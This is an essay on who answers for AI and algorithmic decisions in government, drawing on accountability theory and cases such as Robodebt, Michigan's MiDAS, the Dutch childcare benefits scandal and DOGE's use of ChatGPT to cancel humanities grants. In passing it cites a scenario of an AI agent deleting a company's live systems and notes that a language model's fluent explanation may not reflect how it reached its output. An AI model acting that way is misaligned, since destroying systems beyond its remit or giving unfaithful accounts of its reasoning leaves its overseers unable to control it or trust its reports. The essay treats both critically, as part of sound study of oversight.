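# Who should be accountable for AI decisions in a free society?

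## What does it mean for a government to answer to its citizens?

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In a democracy, the government answers to citizens, who choose the people who govern, can demand reasons from them and can vote them out. These arrangements developed around human officials, but public agencies now pass part of the officials' work to computer systems, from programs that apply a fixed rule to artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody programmed line by line. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) lists unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits among the work that American states handle with AI. People turned down by such a system still want an explanation, but it is not always obvious who should give it.

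### An actor, a forum and a benefit claim

Subjects once had to account to their king. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where he complains that people now use the word "accountability" for almost anything they like about a government. His own definition is narrow. An actor has a duty to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, which is a person or body that can question him and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

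Suppose an agency refuses a woman housing benefit because her income is over the limit, and she appeals to a tribunal. The agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The agency has to give its reasons. The tribunal asks where the income figure came from and learns that a one-off payment inflated it. It finds the refusal wrong and overturns it, and the agency has to pay. If the agency had just published its rules and refusal rates, that would have been transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability, since no particular forum has to examine what is published. Inviting claimants' groups to comment on the rules beforehand would have been participation, whereas accountability concerns what has already been done.

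Answerability, which means giving reasons and facing questions, is one part of accountability. Scholars have disagreed about whether it is enough. Bovens thinks it is not, because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

### The chain from voter to caseworker

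The caseworker who refuses the claim uses delegated power. Voters delegate it to a legislature, the legislature to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each recipient is accountable to whoever delegated the power. As Bovens points out, everyone in the middle of this chain has two roles. A minister, for example, is both a forum to which her civil servants answer and an actor who answers to parliament. Only the voters and the caseworker, at the two ends, have a single role.

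| Who answers | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Supervisor | The supervisor withholds a signature or changes the decision |
| Agency | Minister | The minister issues new instructions |
| Minister | Legislature | Members call for the minister's resignation |
| Legislators | Voters | Voters elect someone else |
| Agency | Court or tribunal | Judges overturn the decision |

The law authorizes courts to call the agency to account, even though they are outside the chain of delegation that gives the agency its power. Courts work from detailed written standards, which is why Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind.

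These controls exist because caseworkers make policy in practice, even if their formal role is only to carry it out. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch student-grants office of earlier decades, where officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head there saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Over the twentieth century, legislators, superiors and judges limited such discretion through principles of equality and proportionality, countersignatures, an objection procedure that Dutch law makes compulsory, and administrative courts that people can use without a lawyer.

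The chain of accountability between a government and its citizens has never worked perfectly. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the drawbacks of parliamentary government. Bovens adds the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A fair test of an AI system compares it with this imperfect chain rather than an ideal one.

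### Why a free society adds courts to elections

Elections are a blunt way to correct a wrong refusal. They come every few years and cover every issue at once, and the woman with the inflated income figure has only one vote. A majority may even be content with a rule that treats her badly. Liberal thinkers from Locke and Montesquieu to the American Federalists therefore wanted other powers to check the government alongside voters, and independent courts and audit offices now hold even popular governments to account.

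Bovens separates this constitutional purpose from the democratic one, popular control, and warns that the two can conflict. A court that strikes down a statute overrules people whom the voters chose, a problem the legal scholar Alexander Bickel called the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". The difficulty is smaller in everyday administration, because a tribunal that overturns a refusal is usually enforcing the legislature's own statute against an agency that misapplied it. But when the statute itself violates a right, a free society lets the right limit the majority, because rights must also protect the people who lost the vote.

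### The right to decide, and deciding well

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions. Writers on algorithms often confuse it with other qualities, which *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) identifies as usually being public acceptance, accuracy or fairness. A benefits system is accepted if people believe it has the right to decide, accurate if its findings match claimants' circumstances, and fair if it treats claimants equitably in procedure and outcome. It could be all three and still lack legitimacy if nobody with the power to authorise it had done so.

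Being able to make better decisions than other people does not give someone the right to decide for them. If you invest well and care about a friend who is bad with money, you would clearly make better choices than he does, but you still have no right to run his finances. Public acceptance does not establish that right either. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning an institution once they deal with it every day. An agency that does have the right to decide will sometimes get a case wrong, and an ordinary mistake does not take that right away.

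Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, tie legitimacy to results. On this view, known as instrumentalism, a system with a good enough record might earn authority. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a person can still object when the results are good, because she has to live under a power that others have no right to hold over her. They consider three possible sources of that right: consent, public reason (justification that citizens of differing outlooks could accept), and democratic procedures that give each citizen equal influence. They find the third most promising.

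A lawful agency does not, they think, need fresh authority to buy software for powers it already has. But the supplier may be a new party to the relationship between the agency and citizens. When American judges began to consult COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk before trial, its maker Northpointe gained an influence over detention that only the state had held. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has objected that AI mostly enters systems that already coerce people and so brings no new demand for legitimacy. His objection works if the software only speeds up what officials were already doing, but it is less convincing where a company chooses what counts as high risk.

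### What the systems are, and where they sit

Researchers are often imprecise about which AI systems they mean. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers, most of them heavily cited, and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. It sorts AI systems into five types, which fall into four broad groups. Each group strains the chain of accountability at a different point.

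The oldest systems, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which check eligibility for public benefits, apply fixed rules that programmers wrote. They do the caseworker's job at the bottom of the chain, and they strain the link between the statute and the people who carry it out, because somebody has to turn legal language into code. Bovens and Zouridis saw discretion pass to the people who do this. Designers of the Dutch grants system, for example, decided how it would treat travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their reading of the law. The program did end problems like those of the sewing and the car, but a few of its designers' choices now affected every applicant. A readable rule can also be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits after six months of continuous unemployment and so excludes women on maternity leave.

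Statistical models score people by using patterns in past records to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each factor a weight that auditors can read. Even experts cannot follow how a deep neural network gets from input to score, a problem researchers call opacity. Officials usually receive scores while a case is still open, and relying on them makes it harder to fulfill the duty to explain decisions. A court that asks why a family scored 17 is looking for a legal reason, but it gets a pattern in old files that no legislature enacted, or only an approximation of that pattern if the model is opaque.

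Language models produce text, and companies train them on huge amounts of general writing before any agency buys them. Governments can use them at any stage of their work, from serving the public to writing rules. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told business owners that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agencies have also begun using AI in rulemaking, in which they write the binding regulations that fill in a statute. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that this could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Since an outside firm trained the model, the agency answers for something that it can neither fully inspect nor control. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, the fluent explanation it writes need not reflect how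 it reached the output.

Agents are AI systems, mostly language models with access to other software, that can take actions such as looking up a record or filing a form, then go on to the next step. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot so that it can query government data by itself. With agents, there may be no single moment when anyone made a decision. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that when agents work through welfare or immigration cases, accountability is lost among those who designed, bought, deployed and oversaw them, as each points to the others.

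Citizens use AI too, and this can strain the institutions that hold government to account. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI increasing demand on public services. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Part of this increase is good for accountability, because people who could not have drafted an appeal before now can. But courts cannot hold government to account effectively if they cannot get through their cases.

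### Deciding and advising

In an automated decision, a computer system decides something that affects a person, without a human judging the case. In decision support, the system scores, ranks or recommends, and a human formally decides. The Dutch grants office shows how decision support can turn into automated decision-making. In the mid-1960s it began using computers to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. From 1986 the computer made the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. The law recognized the change only at this last step, long after officials had stopped doing most of the judging.

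The American veterans' department uses AI to support decisions rather than make them, and its officials told Congress that AI would not replace the people who process claims. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) also reported a congresswoman's account of employees who find the technology producing incorrect information. Whether these errors harm veterans depends on whether staff have time to catch them. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). When AI is labelled "decision support", a person therefore still signs the decision but may not have judged the case themselves.

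### A practice still under construction

Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, describes accountability as a social practice that needs shared norms as well as an actor and a forum. She compares algorithms with a collapsed bridge to show how few such norms algorithms have. If investigators trace the collapse to one beam, they can ask whether the factory cast it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the contractor installed it wrongly, or the operator let too much weight across. For each question, there is already a standard and a party who had to meet it. By contrast, developers have few settled norms for which data to use or when a model is accurate enough, and agencies have even fewer for when they may use one at all. Some norms are appearing. For example, a Canadian directive, discussed in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), requires federal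 agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems that they deploy. Johnson thinks that demands for an explanation help to create such norms, even when the actor denies owing one.

She also holds that an algorithm cannot be the actor, because it has no obligations, cannot explain itself or respond to questioning, and cannot face consequences. Language models have weakened the claim about explanation and questioning, since they now respond to questions at length, but the claims about obligations and consequences are harder to rebut. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) puts an AI agent in the actor's place and takes it through Bovens's stages, ending with a sanction and then an update to the system. The update may well prevent the next error, but it leaves open who is responsible for the last one. Engin and colleagues call a system "answerable" if auditors can log and inspect its outputs,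 and reserve "accountable" for humans and their institutions. They do so because authorisation, the act of giving someone the power to decide, is a relationship between people, and not because they assume human judgement is better.

If a purchased model had flagged the woman's housing benefit claim and a caseworker had followed it, the caseworker, the manager who set the threshold, or the developer might be responsible. Who authorised the system is a separate question, because the statute may give the decision to "an officer" without mentioning software. The agency must explain what she needs to know to contest the refusal, which may be just the income figure or may include how the model weighed it. Someone else may have the power to change or stop the system. The tribunal can reverse her refusal and leave the model running, while only the company can alter it.

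An agency can settle one of these questions and fail on the next. It might name a responsible official who has no say over the model. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rules this out, arguing that whoever is responsible must have room to decide as well as something to lose. Or the agency might use a second AI to check the first, but Engin and colleagues observe that this lengthens the chain of accountability without bringing it to a person.

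## What has happened when governments let algorithms decide?

Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme continued for years after tribunal members began ruling against its method. Michigan's unemployment agency and the Dutch tax office also used computer systems in ways that wronged thousands of people. These systems predate today's language models, but in 2025 American officials used ChatGPT to help choose which research grants to cancel.

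### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because payments fell as earnings rose. The tax office supplied yearly figures. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services averaged a person's yearly income and used the result to look for overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, traced the scheme to a 2015 budget measure that aimed to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. To disprove a debt, someone might therefore need five-year-old payslips.

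Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She reports this correctly and owes nothing. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she had no work. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 (half of A$900) in each fortnight on benefits. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$5,850.

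If she had earned a steady A$1,000 all year, the average would have been right. The invented debts therefore fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone on benefits who earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$50 under the same rule, but her average is A$100, so she loses nothing.

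The Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the royal commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

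Tribunal members spotted the error early. Community Legal Centres Australia reports "numerous" first-tier rulings against averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which stopped the scheme. Each ruling settled only one person's debt and the tribunal did not publish it, so the next person had to argue the case from the beginning. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a legal aid client.

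It took much longer to establish who was responsible. A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, which reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) lists former prime minister Scott Morrison among those the Commission criticised, for failing to look properly into averaging when he was social services minister. The Commission also thought there were signs of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate abuse of official power. It recommended referring several people for prosecution, but their names are in a sealed chapter and were not made public.

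The Commission did not recommend a compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex. SBS reported that the Commission wanted the government to raise welfare payments instead. Higher payments would help future claimants at least as much as the people Robodebt had wronged, many of whom no longer claimed welfare.

The software caused very little of this failure, since a clerk with a calculator would have reached the same A$5,850. The Commission found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law, and that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Automation made the policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the official who might have called an employer before sending a bill.

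### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, that he had intentionally misled it, and that he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested through the agency's website. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it then returned his money.

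Teddy Broe missed the deadline to protest. He said the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer opened because he was no longer on benefits. His bill passed $8,000, and the agency took his tax refunds before deciding in his favour.

The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

Bauserman and Broe alleged that the agency's questionnaires did not explain why it suspected people, that many claimants never received them, and that MiDAS did not take into account any evidence claimants sent. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it was filed too late, but the Supreme Court revived it in 2019. In July 2022 the Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could seek damages from the state for a violation of due process, the right to fair notice and a hearing before the government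 takes their property. The court had to assume for this ruling that the allegations were true, so it did not establish how the system worked.

Justice Cavanagh, for the majority, argued that a right without a remedy is only a hope, and that Michigan's unemployment law offered no adequate remedy. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a claim for damages and that the court was taking over the legislature's power. Both were defending a form of accountability, Cavanagh by making the agency answer to the people it had accused and Viviano by keeping judges within their constitutional powers. Cavanagh has the better argument in this case, because an agency that only has to refund what it wrongly took has little reason to avoid making more false accusations.

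The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nearly eight years after Bauserman's first notice. Because he had sued the agency, his case did not require any particular official or the firms that built the system to explain what had gone wrong.

The software was more at fault here than in Australia, perhaps for half of what went wrong. A system whose accusations are wrong nine times out of ten works badly, whether or not it is legal. But managers chose to let it issue fraud findings that nobody had checked, and to post the notices where former claimants were unlikely to look.

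### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax office, which paid it, used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The model supported decisions that officials made under very harsh rules. From 2012, as NL Times (2020) explains, the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the bill. It regarded dual nationality as suspicious. It stopped benefits without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. If a parent received €10,000 and paid €300 less than her own share, a proportionate correction would have cost her a few hundred euros, but the office could ask for the whole €10,000.

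Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the childcare benefit scandal from 2004 to 2019 and puts the number of parents affected in the tens of thousands. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), also from Dutch News, describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Fines took their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two young daughters went into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the first gives a figure of just over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of those children would have stayed at home if the tax office had left their parents alone, though debts of this size can break up a family.

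The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017. Over the next few years, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, a lawyer for some of the parents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions until the government could no longer treat the cases as isolated mistakes. A parliamentary committee began work in July 2020 and reported in December that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

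Parliament then ordered a second inquiry. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents* explains that the first had revealed what happened but not how it could have happened. The second committee reported in February 2024 and blamed every branch of the state. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the committee found that cabinet and parliament failed citizens, the tax office acted unlawfully, and judges offered no protection.

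Software played a fairly small part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although the case is a standard example of algorithmic injustice. The software influenced which families officials examined, which mattered a great deal to parents with a second nationality. If the tax office had picked families by lottery, the checks would have been less discriminatory, but the repayment rule would still have ruined the families picked.

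### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructed how officials had chosen the grants. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated their grants for links to such work. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI.

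One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project with veterans in West Texas. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

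Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, formally had the authority to decide, but nobody told him about ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects that clearly had nothing to do with DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald only allowed others to use his name, so he was less involved than an official who approves a computer's recommendation without reviewing it.

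The grantees sued in May 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that McMahon suspended the cancellations in July because they probably violated the right to free speech. She did not yet know about ChatGPT's role. The government had given her 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After she ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. Those documents and the officials' testimony revealed what Fox had done.

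McMahon ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026. She held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. She wrote that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT". A classification produced by an AI system counts as the government's own under the constitution once officials adopt it. This leaves open which official to blame. Kornfield reported in *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* that the order rescinded the letters without requiring immediate payment.

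Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd, and the vague question encouraged them. But even a perfect classifier would not have made the cancellations lawful, because DOGE had no authority to make them and was punishing grantees for their subjects and views. Fox had also found many of his targets by searching for words such as "gay" and "tribal". So the main problems were who decided and on what grounds. ChatGPT mainly helped two people with no background in the humanities work through more than a thousand projects in under three weeks, and supplied an apparent reason for each decision.

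### Which forums worked

| Case | Harm began | Harm stopped | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | Royal Commission report, July 2023 |
| MiDAS (Bauserman) | December 2014 | September 2015 | Ruling that he could seek damages, July 2022 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004, or 2012 in some accounts | 2019 | Parliamentary reports, December 2020 and February 2024 |
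| Humanities grants | April 2025 | July 2025 | Ruling against the government, May 2026 |

Courts did best when a case challenged the whole system and the judge could force the government to hand over documents. The humanities grantees had both advantages. They also had the support of national associations and good lawyers, which probably explains much of why their case moved so quickly. People on benefits rarely have such help. Dutch parents went to court for years and lost, because judges accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law.

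Ombudsmen and regulators had less effect. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Robodebt Commission harshly criticised both the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman reached the right conclusion three years before parliament did, but the tax office carried on. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone seems to secure redress mainly when an agency is willing to admit a mistake, and these agencies were unwilling to do so.

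Journalists have no formal powers either, but they can compare hundreds of complaints, which a tribunal deciding one appeal cannot do. The Conversation credited the remedy for Robodebt's victims to a combination of community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. The big public inquiries gave by far the best explanations of what had gone wrong, but they came last, after the harm had stopped and many of those responsible had changed jobs.

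Elections are harder to judge as a form of accountability. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to first place and returned to office in a coalition of the same four parties. Voters were also weighing the pandemic and other issues, and the wronged parents numbered tens of thousands in an electorate of about 13 million, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that voters forgave him. But resignation is a weak penalty for this kind of wrong if voters can undo it within months for unrelated reasons.

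Voters may also have contributed. The 2024 inquiry blamed a "hardened political and social climate" for the hunt for fraudsters, and politicians who promise to be tough on benefit fraud are usually responding to the public. Elections were more useful in Australia, where the government changed in May 2022 and the new one set up the Royal Commission within three months. Ministers seldom want to investigate themselves, so a change of government can lead to an inquiry that the old government would not have held.

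### Human mistakes and recorded mistakes

A fair comparison has to include the mistakes people make without algorithms, such as those in the Dutch effort to compensate parents. NL Times (2026) reported in June that an investigation by the newspaper *NRC* had found that about 20,000 parents received compensation in error. Officials had assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, and the government decided to believe anyone who said that no letter had come. After years of disbelief, that choice was humane but expensive. The ministry replied that it could not tell how many payments were wrong "without reassessing all individual files".

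A uniform error is easier to trace. Every debt based on averaging had the same flaw, so a search for averaged debts would find all of them. Michigan's agency could likewise pull up the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and review them together. Even the ChatGPT answers were useful as evidence, because McMahon could compare the two veterans' projects and read why one had lost its grant and the other had not. An official who cut a grant out of dislike for Chinese American history would probably not have recorded that reason.

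This is an advantage of automation, but only if people keep the record and give it to someone who can act on it. The government left ChatGPT out of the first documents it gave McMahon, and some of the officials' messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had been deleted automatically. Even when an error is found, it can't always be reversed. Michigan could return a tax refund, but in the Netherlands, 722 families in the benefits scandal had asked for help after losing their children, and by early 2024 the children were home again in 23 cases.

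## Who is responsible when no single person made the decision?

When a public decision harms someone, the official who drafted the rule, the engineers who wrote the software and the caseworker who sent the letter can each say, often truthfully, that others did more. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the two usual answers. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person knew and did, while blaming the whole organisation treats the clerk who objected the same as the manager who overruled him.

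In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson looks instead for responsible individuals. For Thompson, people are responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do, and if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Officials often argue that if they had not signed a letter, a colleague would have. Thompson replies that every colleague could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible for a letter that somebody signed. Officials also plead ignorance, but Thompson rejects that excuse if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

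In an invented case, a housing agency buys a model that selects benefit claims for investigation and retrains every month on what investigators find. People who move often make more paperwork errors, so the model starts to flag them. It flags a woman who has moved three times to escape a violent ex-husband, and a caseworker with forty flagged files to clear that day stops her benefit. By Thompson's tests, the manager who set the workload bears some responsibility, because anyone could predict that rushed staff would make such mistakes. But Thompson accepts that after a large disaster, the individual faults of everyone involved may not account for all the damage.

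The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and thinks a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. Suppose the agency's three board members will buy the model only if it is accurate, lawful and affordable. Each member doubts a different one of the three. They vote on each point separately, every point passes two to one, and the agency buys a model that all three would have rejected. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. In this example they seem right, since any member could have foreseen the result and asked for a vote on the purchase itself.

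Hannah Arendt thought whole governments could work like this. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is its worst form, because there is "no one left who could even be asked to answer". Arendt exaggerated, since inquiries into failures such as Robodebt did find people who had made the important choices. But her description fits the experience of someone who receives a demand for money and cannot find anyone to dispute it with.

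### Four barriers in computing

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways in which computers make it harder to hold anyone to account. She and her co-authors updated them for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

The first barrier to accountability is "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a result. Software often adds more contributors. A small firm may adapt a model that a large company trained on data that a third company collected. The second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were unavoidable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. It will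 misjudge about 60 patients in every 1,000, and the developer can tell each of them that some errors were expected. That is true, but better data might still have prevented the error in their case.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Her last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim full ownership rights over their software but use licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues trace these barriers largely to how the industry makes and sells software. A government can therefore remove some of them, for example by refusing to sign a contract that frees the supplier from liability.

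### Is there a responsibility gap?

A more radical argument holds that sometimes there is nobody to find. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer did not program the lift to do this and could not have predicted it. The argument has four steps:

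1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. Nobody else has enough control either, so nobody is responsible for some of what it does.
4. Society cannot do without such machines, so it cannot avoid this gap.

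Responsibility does require control, but control over a risk can be enough. A man who lets a vicious dog run loose cannot predict whom it will bite, but he is still to blame for the bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate issue, but in government it is usually the main one. The housing agency could not have known that its model would flag this particular woman, but it could have known that a model retraining itself every month might pick up a pattern nobody had checked.

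Machines that learn in use are also less common in government than the argument implies. Robodebt's averaging, for example, did not learn. Most AI models, including language models, stop learning before release, and somebody decides when to install the next version. These models can still surprise their makers, because nobody can test every input in advance. Matthias objects that good average performance, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, does not rule out a particular error. But regulators approve medicines on evidence of average results, and they are answerable for those approvals.

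The claim that nobody has enough control is the weakest step. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) consider an AI agent that deletes a company's live systems. Somebody gave the agent permission to delete things, somebody trained it, and somebody approved its use. They blame part of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. Medsker and Virmani agree with Matthias that no one person controls the whole process, but several people who each control part of it can share the responsibility.

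The machines are not always necessary, either. Matthias's examples include planetary exploration and cancer diagnosis in places with no senior pathologist, whereas a housing agency could hire more investigators. He counts human supervision as impossible when it costs too much, but a government that will not pay to check its decisions is making a budget choice. This reply gets weaker as AI-written claims and appeals pile up, because refusing to automate can also leave people waiting months for money they need.

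So the gap exists, but it is small, consisting of harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even with careful testing and supervision. Matthias himself describes how societies already handle such accidents. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and everyone shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A state could compensate the woman in the same way.

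### The people nearest the decision

The caseworker is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the letter and she could have stopped it. Her job is to use judgment, so blaming the computer is a poor excuse. But she had forty files, could not see why the model had flagged this one, and may have expected trouble if she ignored the flag.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human tends to absorb blame for things they barely controlled, protecting the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water, and operators, who thought there was too much, shut off the pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but designers had left out the gauge and managers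 had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. She deserved some blame because she had been looking down instead of at the road, but Uber had given her the tedious job of catching its software's mistakes.

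Elish also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard of it, months of investigation had traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the machine rather than the technicians. This suggests that operators are blamed most when the public learns of a disaster before its causes are clear. Because Elish studied a few famous accidents, her work shows how blame gets misplaced but not how often. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) provides experimental support for her argument.

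### Managers, ministers and legislators

The case against the head of the agency is stronger, because she chose the model, set the workload and saw the complaints. She may answer that she inherited the system, or that the minister left her no choice. Thompson would ask what choices she did have. If she could not afford more staff, she could still have investigated fewer claims. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, says institutions should be held responsible for the algorithms they use even when they cannot explain the results in detail. Under this principle, which Johnson quotes, an agency cannot use opacity as a defence. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, would also make agencies accountable for AI that their suppliers operate.

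A minister is easy to identify, Parliament can question him, and he can change the policy everywhere at once. But he cannot know about every file, and he may have been in another job when the agency bought the model. Blaming him for the caseworker's mistake makes sense only if he created the conditions for it, for example by demanding savings that no careful agency could deliver.

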